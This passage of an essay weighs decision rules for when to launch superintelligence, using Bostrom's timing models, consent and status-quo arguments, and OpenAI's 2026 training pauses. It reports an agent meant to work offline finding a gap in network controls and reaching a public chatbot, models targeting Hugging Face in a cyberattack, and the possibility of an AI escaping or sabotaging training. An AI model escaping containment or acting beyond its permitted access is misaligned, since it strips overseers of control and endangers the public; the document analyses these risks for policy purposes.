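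The government could then tell the families that no available policy was better than Delay on every defensible view, and that a public commitment favored Delay over Proceed. This would justify the choice, though less strongly than the families might want. It would not settle whether the government may impose such risks on people who never consented to them.

The government should also address the loss to people who needed faster medical progress. Nothing outweighed their claim, so it still holds after the decision. Paying for medical research that the pause does not restrict would partly meet it. If the country chose Proceed instead, citizens at w = 50 would have a similar claim to more spending on preventing a takeover. In either case, a right to challenge the decision is most useful before the policy begins, because people whom the policy kills cannot appeal, and a takeover might leave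 nobody with the power to hear an appeal.

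## Whether the rules favour precaution or permission toward AI development

The figures for Proceed and Delay are invented, but people disagree about real AI development in much the same way. Someone who counts only people now alive may think that advanced AI is worth a large risk of extinction, because without it everyone alive will die of something else. Someone who gives future generations equal weight may think that a slightly safer future is well worth decades of delay. The rules for choosing under an imprecise valuation can favor either policy, depending mainly on how much risk each year of delay would remove.

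### The case for launching soon

A common definition of superintelligence, which *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) adopts, is AI "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) works out what follows if only people now alive count. Without superintelligence, they have about 40 years left on average. With it, medicine might keep everyone's annual chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old today, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years (1/0.0007).

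Suppose that launching superintelligence has a probability x of killing everyone immediately. Launching now then gives people a longer life expectancy than never launching if:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

So x must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. The threshold depends heavily on how much longer people would live. If success raised life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, the threshold would be 33%.

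A choice between now and never leaves out the possibility of waiting until AI is safer. In Bostrom's simplest timing model, everyone has a 1-in-40 chance of dying in each year before the launch, and safety research lowers the risk of annihilation by a fixed proportion each year. Let p be the risk now and r the continuous rate at which it falls, with m₀ = 1/40 and m₁ = 1/1,400 for the death rates before and after a successful launch. The delay that maximizes life expectancy is:

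t = (1/r) × ln[p(r + m₀) / (m₀ − m₁)]

If this is negative, the best policy is to launch at once. The table gives some results.

| Risk now | Risk falls 1% a year | Falls 10% a year | Falls 50% a year | Falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | no delay | no delay | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | no delay | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | no delay | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
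| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

Long delays make sense only if the initial risk is high and safety improves fairly slowly. If safety improves quickly, researchers soon finish most of the work, and if it hardly improves, people die during the delay for very little gain in safety.

Other assumptions change the advice. If the risk is 50% and falls by 1% a year, discounting later years of life by 3% a year raises the best delay from zero to 29 years. If life after a successful launch would also be twice as good, the best delay falls back to zero. Adding a typical degree of risk aversion raises it to 4.4 years.

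The timing of a pause also matters, because researchers may learn most about safety once they can study the finished system. In one scenario, the system already exists with a 20% risk, which falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, 25% a year for the next year, and 5% a year after that. The best delay is then 1.3 years. Bostrom's advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it.

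The simplest model probably exaggerates the harm of a short delay. A 1-in-40 chance of death each year would mean 200 million deaths a year among eight billion people, but Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year. The constant rate gives the right average lifespan, but most people now alive are fairly young and unlikely to die in the next few years. For a 10% risk that falls by a tenth each year, the best choice under the model is to launch at once. With the actual death rate, the same formula gives a best wait of about four and a half years, or slightly less because death rates rise as people age.

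### What people care about besides living longer

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* states that its analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. In an online discussion of the paper, Bostrom says he would not argue that the person-affecting stance is correct, but suggests it may be one part of a more plausible view. An official with an imprecise valuation can similarly use the model as one acceptable valuation among several.

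In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström finds these disclaimers inadequate because policymakers may take the recommendations literally, and because a researcher is responsible for choosing to publish this analysis while postponing the one about future generations. That is a reasonable complaint about how the paper might influence people, but it doesn't show that the calculation is wrong.

A more damaging objection is that the model measures well-being and mostly ignores people's other preferences. Häggström doubts that an average person would accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. If lifespan were all that mattered, refusing would be hard to defend, because someone who turned down a 1% risk of death for 1,400 years instead of 40 would be valuing the extra 1,360 years at no more than about 1% of the first 40. But people might refuse because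 they doubt they would get the longer life, or because they care what happens to everyone else. Jan Kulveit points out in the online discussion that people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end.

Another participant in the discussion applies the same reasoning to earlier generations. Suppose people in 1800 had been offered a 10% chance of living for 1,400 years and a 90% chance of human extinction. Their life expectancy would have risen to 140 years, so under the model they should have accepted, and probably nobody now alive would exist.

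These objections suggest that w should be above zero even for someone who considers only people now alive, because many of them care about what happens after they die, but it is unclear how far above. One contributor to the discussion cites a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people did not regard extinction as uniquely bad when asked without further explanation. Falling birth rates and low spending on the distant future also suggest a low w, although people may simply not have thought much about extinction.

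### The case for a long delay

If future people count as much as present ones, delay seems much easier to justify. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that very long delays can be worthwhile from an impersonal perspective if they lower existential risk. Suppose a good future would last a billion years, with each year equally valuable. A century's delay would lose only a ten-millionth of that value, so the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of losing that future by more than about a hundred-thousandth of a percentage point.

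*The standard case for delaying AI* replies that this argument relies on more than utilitarianism. A utilitarian also counts the welfare of AI systems, so a takeover by systems with good lives might not destroy most of the future's value. The argument for delay therefore needs a reason to think those systems would lack consciousness, would suffer, or would matter less than humans. That lowers w for some people but doesn't remove the case for delay, because nobody knows whether such systems would have good lives.

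Delay is risky even for someone who thinks only about the long term, since another catastrophe might happen first. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) compares the one-off risk of launching advanced AI with the background risk that builds up while the world waits. In this model, the best time to launch is when the proportional increase in the chance of success from another year of safety work equals the chance of some other existential catastrophe that year. If another year would lower the launch risk from 10% to 9.9%, the chance of success would rise from 90% to 90.1%, a proportional increase of about 0.11%. Waiting is then worthwhile if the background risk is 0.1% a year, but not if it is 0.2%. Binder was surprised by how easily an AI risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

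Estimates of the background risk are largely guesswork. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics over the following century at about 1 in 30, or roughly 0.03% a year if spread evenly. At that rate, a ten-year delay would add about a third of a percentage point, far less than the five points that Delay removes in the example. But weaker AI systems could raise the background risk during a pause. Bostrom mentions new bioweapons, swarms of autonomous drones and a major war as dangers that might arrive before superintelligence. Superintelligence would reduce these dangers only if people could control it and used it for that purpose.

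### When maximality permits both policies

We can now put the two perspectives into one calculation. Suppose launching superintelligence today has a 10% chance of causing extinction and otherwise ends nearly all deaths, so that a year's delay costs about 62 million lives. Those people lose the longer life only if the launch would have succeeded, which has a 90% chance, so the expected cost is about 56 million lives. Extinction would kill eight billion people and destroy the long-term future, for a total loss equivalent to 8 + w billion deaths. If the delay lowers the chance of extinction by c, it is worthwhile when:

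c(8 + w) > 0.056

The table applies maximality to the choice between launching now and waiting a year, with w anywhere from 0 to 50. For waiting to be better, it must lower the risk by about 0.7 percentage points if w = 0, but only by about 0.1 points if w = 50.

| Reduction in risk from a year's delay | Delay is better if w is above | Maximality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | any weight in the range | requires delay |
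| 0.5 points | about 3 | permits both |
| 0.2 points | about 20 | permits both |
| 0.05 points | about 104 | requires launch |

Maximality does not consistently favour caution or permission. It allows both choices only if the break-even weight falls within the range, as it does for Proceed and Delay. If the break-even weight falls outside the range, even people who disagree completely about future generations should make the same choice. For example, if safety research is going well enough to reduce risk by one percentage point each year, a person who cares only about those now alive should wait too.

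In these figures, the only harm from a pause is the deaths that earlier success would have prevented. Deaths from a war over enforcing the pause would raise the break-even weight. A slower spread of new treatments would lower it, because a launch today would save fewer lives in its first year.

### Why the worst-case rule need not favor delay

The worst-case rule picks Delay over Proceed once the top of the range is above 10, and minimax regret does so once it is above 20, so both rules look cautious. But as the top of the range rises, present deaths count for less and less under the worst-case rule, and it eventually picks whichever policy has the lowest chance of losing the future, which may not be a pause.

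A pause might raise the chance of losing the future, and Bostrom lists many ways this could happen. Development might move to less cooperative states or into secret military programs. Chips and algorithms might keep improving, so that AI advances suddenly when the pause ends. The agencies that enforce the pause might gain enough power to create a permanent dictatorship. If problems like these raised Delay's chance of losing the future from 5% to 11%, Proceed would be better at every weight from 0 upward, and the worst-case rule would choose it.

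The most cautious rule can also favor measures that go well beyond a pause. If the range extends beyond 270, it ranks the Forcible ban above Delay, and an official who followed it would end up attacking other countries' data centers.

There may also be a better policy than any of these. Suppose a Late pause, which follows Bostrom's advice to develop quickly and then pause before deployment, had an expected loss of 1.1 + 0.04w. It would be better than Delay at every weight, and better than Proceed at any weight above about 1.7. The worst-case rule would then select Late pause. Maximality would still permit Proceed, but would exclude Delay and Short delay.

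It is doubtful that a Late pause could do this well. A developer would have to recognize dangerous systems in time and stop when the commercial rewards are greatest. The policy also depends on systems being harmless until deployment, but an AI system could escape or sabotage its developer's work during training. Still, a government that considers only whether to pause now may be comparing two policies that are both worse than a third.

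### What counts as the default

The status-quo rule gives a large advantage to whichever policy counts as the default. If the default is continued development, supporters of a one-year pause have to show that the pause is better even at w = 0, which requires it to lower the risk by more than about 0.7 percentage points. If the default is to wait, supporters of a launch have to show that waiting is worse even at w = 50, which requires it to lower the risk by less than about 0.1 points. If the reduction is between those figures, the default stands. Probably no one could measure the effect of a pause precisely enough to show whether it is above or below either figure, so in practice the default would nearly always remain in place.

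US national policy defaults to continued AI development. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that President Trump said in September that the country would not be "putting on brakes". In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI similarly calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI, but it also wants limits on how far superintelligence can exceed human abilities.

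OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes a different default for individual training runs. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful behavior. A run without adequate documentation would stop. This requirement is still much easier to satisfy than the status-quo rule, because a developer would have to show only that the run was safe enough, not that continuing was better at every acceptable weight.

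Supporters of precaution and supporters of permission can both claim to defend the status quo. Companies are already building more capable models, so stopping them would be a change. But people have always lived without superintelligence, and launching it would be a much larger change. The first description seems right if the status quo means whatever people are currently doing, and the second if it means the condition of the world that a decision would disturb.

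Neither description of the default gives a reason to favor it. Going without superintelligence would leave people exposed to disease and aging, and Bostrom compares this to leaving a serious heart condition untreated. Continuing to build would expose them to a growing risk from AI. A government that wants to break the tie in favor of caution needs a reason other than that caution is the default.

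### Irreversible losses

One such reason is that a launch can't be undone, while a government that waits can still launch later. This is a real difference between the policies, but deaths during a delay are irreversible too. If a patient whom superintelligence would have cured dies before the launch, the launch can't help them.

The value of w already reflects how large and how permanent the loss of humanity's whole future would be. Someone who sets w at 5 after considering this has no reason to raise it again on the grounds that a takeover would last forever, or that it would be a much larger irreversible loss than the death of some of humanity's members.

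Delay might also become permanent. Bostrom compares a society that keeps postponing superintelligence with a swimmer who is always about to get into cold water. Even if everyone is rational, the people in charge may always be healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades, and by then others with the same preference may have replaced them. A strict worldwide ban would make this more likely, because no country could continue development and show the others what they were missing.

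The remaining argument for waiting is that it usually preserves more options for the group making the decision. This is valuable if the group might later choose better than it would now, but not if nobody will learn anything new or be able to act on what they learn.

### Risks that people have not agreed to

A second reason for caution is that a few companies would impose a risk of death on everyone. In the surgery comparison, the patient decides whether to have the operation. Häggström objects that the argument for a quick launch leaves out consent. Requiring everyone on Earth to agree would in effect ban superintelligence, so Häggström asks for the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population.

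The objection rests on something that expected deaths don't measure. Bostrom notes that the risk in the model could stand for the expected share of people who die, so a 50% chance of extinction counts the same as the certain death of half the population. If only lifespan matters, a policy that killed a random half of humanity to give the rest 1,400 years of life would be very worthwhile. Most people would call it mass murder, in large part because the victims did not consent.

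People who would die during a delay have not consented either. The old and the seriously ill have the most to gain from an early AI launch and the least time to wait for a safer one, yet a majority of healthy people could vote for a twenty-year pause that many of the sick would not survive. Bostrom argues that poor people often have similar reasons to prefer speed, and that giving priority to the worst off would therefore favor an earlier launch.

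Defenders of caution can distinguish between killing people and failing to save them. A company that launched a lethal system would kill people, whereas a company that waited would only fail to provide a cure. The distinction is less clear for a government moratorium, because the government would be preventing others from developing the cure, which is closer to stopping a rescuer than to declining to rescue someone.

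Consent therefore supports limiting who may decide more than it supports any one policy. No company should launch superintelligence based on its own estimate of everyone's interests, even if the estimate is correct. This favours not launching until there is a legitimate public decision. But if the public voted to accept the risk, the same principle would give the government a reason to allow the launch. Future generations can't vote, so consent alone can't settle how much weight their interests should have.

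### Waiting for better information

The third argument for caution is that a delay gives people time to learn how dangerous AI is. Someone who can wait and launch only if the evidence is favourable is in a better position than someone who has to choose a launch date now.

Bostrom models this by supposing that the initial risk could be any of seven levels from 1% to 99%, all equally likely. Researchers run a new test each time safety work has lowered the system's risk by another fifth. A system with a risk of r fails a test with probability r, so very dangerous systems usually fail repeatedly. After each test, the developer updates its estimate of the risk and decides whether to launch or wait.

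*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* models eight scenarios. Testing raises expected utility in all of them, but in at least two it doesn't lengthen the delay.

| Safety progress after the first 1.3 years | Average delay without tests | Average delay with tests | Risk at launch without tests | Risk at launch with tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a year for five years | 3.9 years | 5.1 years | 22.9% | 20.6% |
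| 10% a year for five years | 6.3 years | 4.2 years | 15.4% | 16.9% |

In the second scenario, the developer launches sooner on average and accepts a slightly higher risk, because passing the tests gives it enough confidence to stop waiting. Better information is therefore a reason for a flexible policy, which may lead to an earlier launch than a fixed pause would.

The argument also depends on when the evidence will arrive. If researchers can learn most only by studying a nearly finished system, they may learn little from a long pause before anyone can build that system. An early pause could be more useful if weaker models reveal the relevant dangers, or if researchers need theoretical work. Tests have no value if a developer would launch the system regardless of the results.

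Evidence about safety can also make it unnecessary to settle the value of w. If officials learned that another year of safety work would lower the risk by two percentage points, waiting would be better at every weight from 0 to 50. If it would lower the risk by only 0.01 points, launching would be better at every weight in that range. Of the three arguments for breaking the tie toward caution, this is the most persuasive for a short pause, because it gives the pause a purpose and a basis for deciding when to end it.

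### The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused some of its work twice in 2026. The first pause followed a July cyberattack in which the company's models targeted the AI startup Hugging Face. OpenAI says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it also had early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. For two weeks, it stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment while it improved the isolation and monitoring of its training systems. When it published this account on August 18, its largest planned run was still on hold.

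The second pause was broader. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), an agent that was supposed to work offline found a gap in OpenAI's network controls on September 20 and reached a public chatbot. The company stopped that run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It said the pause would last until it had confirmed the repair and tried to break the system again.

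Anthropic delayed work on a model even though no incident had prompted it to. 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后OpenAI也呼吁放缓AI发展* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how the company postponed the initial training of its next frontier model by six weeks.

Short pauses are much easier to justify than Delay. Even if a two-week pause postponed a successful launch of superintelligence by the full two weeks, it would lead to about 2.4 million deaths at the current death rate. With a 10% risk of extinction, the pause would be worthwhile if it lowered that risk by about 0.03 percentage points at w = 0, or about 0.004 points at w = 50. It is hard to say whether repairing a gap in network controls lowered the risk that much in 2026, but the same repair could easily do so shortly before the launch of a system capable of taking over.

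A twenty-year moratorium would result in about 1.2 billion more deaths if superintelligence would otherwise have prevented them. Removing a 10% risk of extinction entirely would save only 0.8 billion lives in expectation, so at w = 0 the moratorium would be worse than launching however much it reduced the risk. At w = 50, it would be better than launching if it lowered the risk from 10% to below about 8%. Whether the moratorium is better than launching therefore depends heavily on the valuation, so we can infer almost nothing about it from evidence that a two-week pause is worthwhile on every valuation.

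Bostrom distinguishes a pause by a leading company, which gives up part of its lead, from a moratorium that governments impose. The company's pause needs no inspectors or threats of force, but competitive pressure limits how long it can last. OpenAI could end its pauses when its staff were satisfied, and other companies remained free to continue in the meantime. A worldwide moratorium would have to stop the companies and states that least wanted to stop, and most of its risk of war would come from enforcing it.

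The pauses show that developers can interrupt expensive work when they find a specific danger. They also give some idea of what a well-designed pause needs, since OpenAI knew which fault it had to repair and which tests it had to run before resuming. According to Condon, the company expects to pause again as new problems emerge. A series of short pauses could add up to a substantial delay, but each would need its own justification. Supporters of a long moratorium would have to specify in advance what evidence would end it and who would have the authority to judge that evidence.
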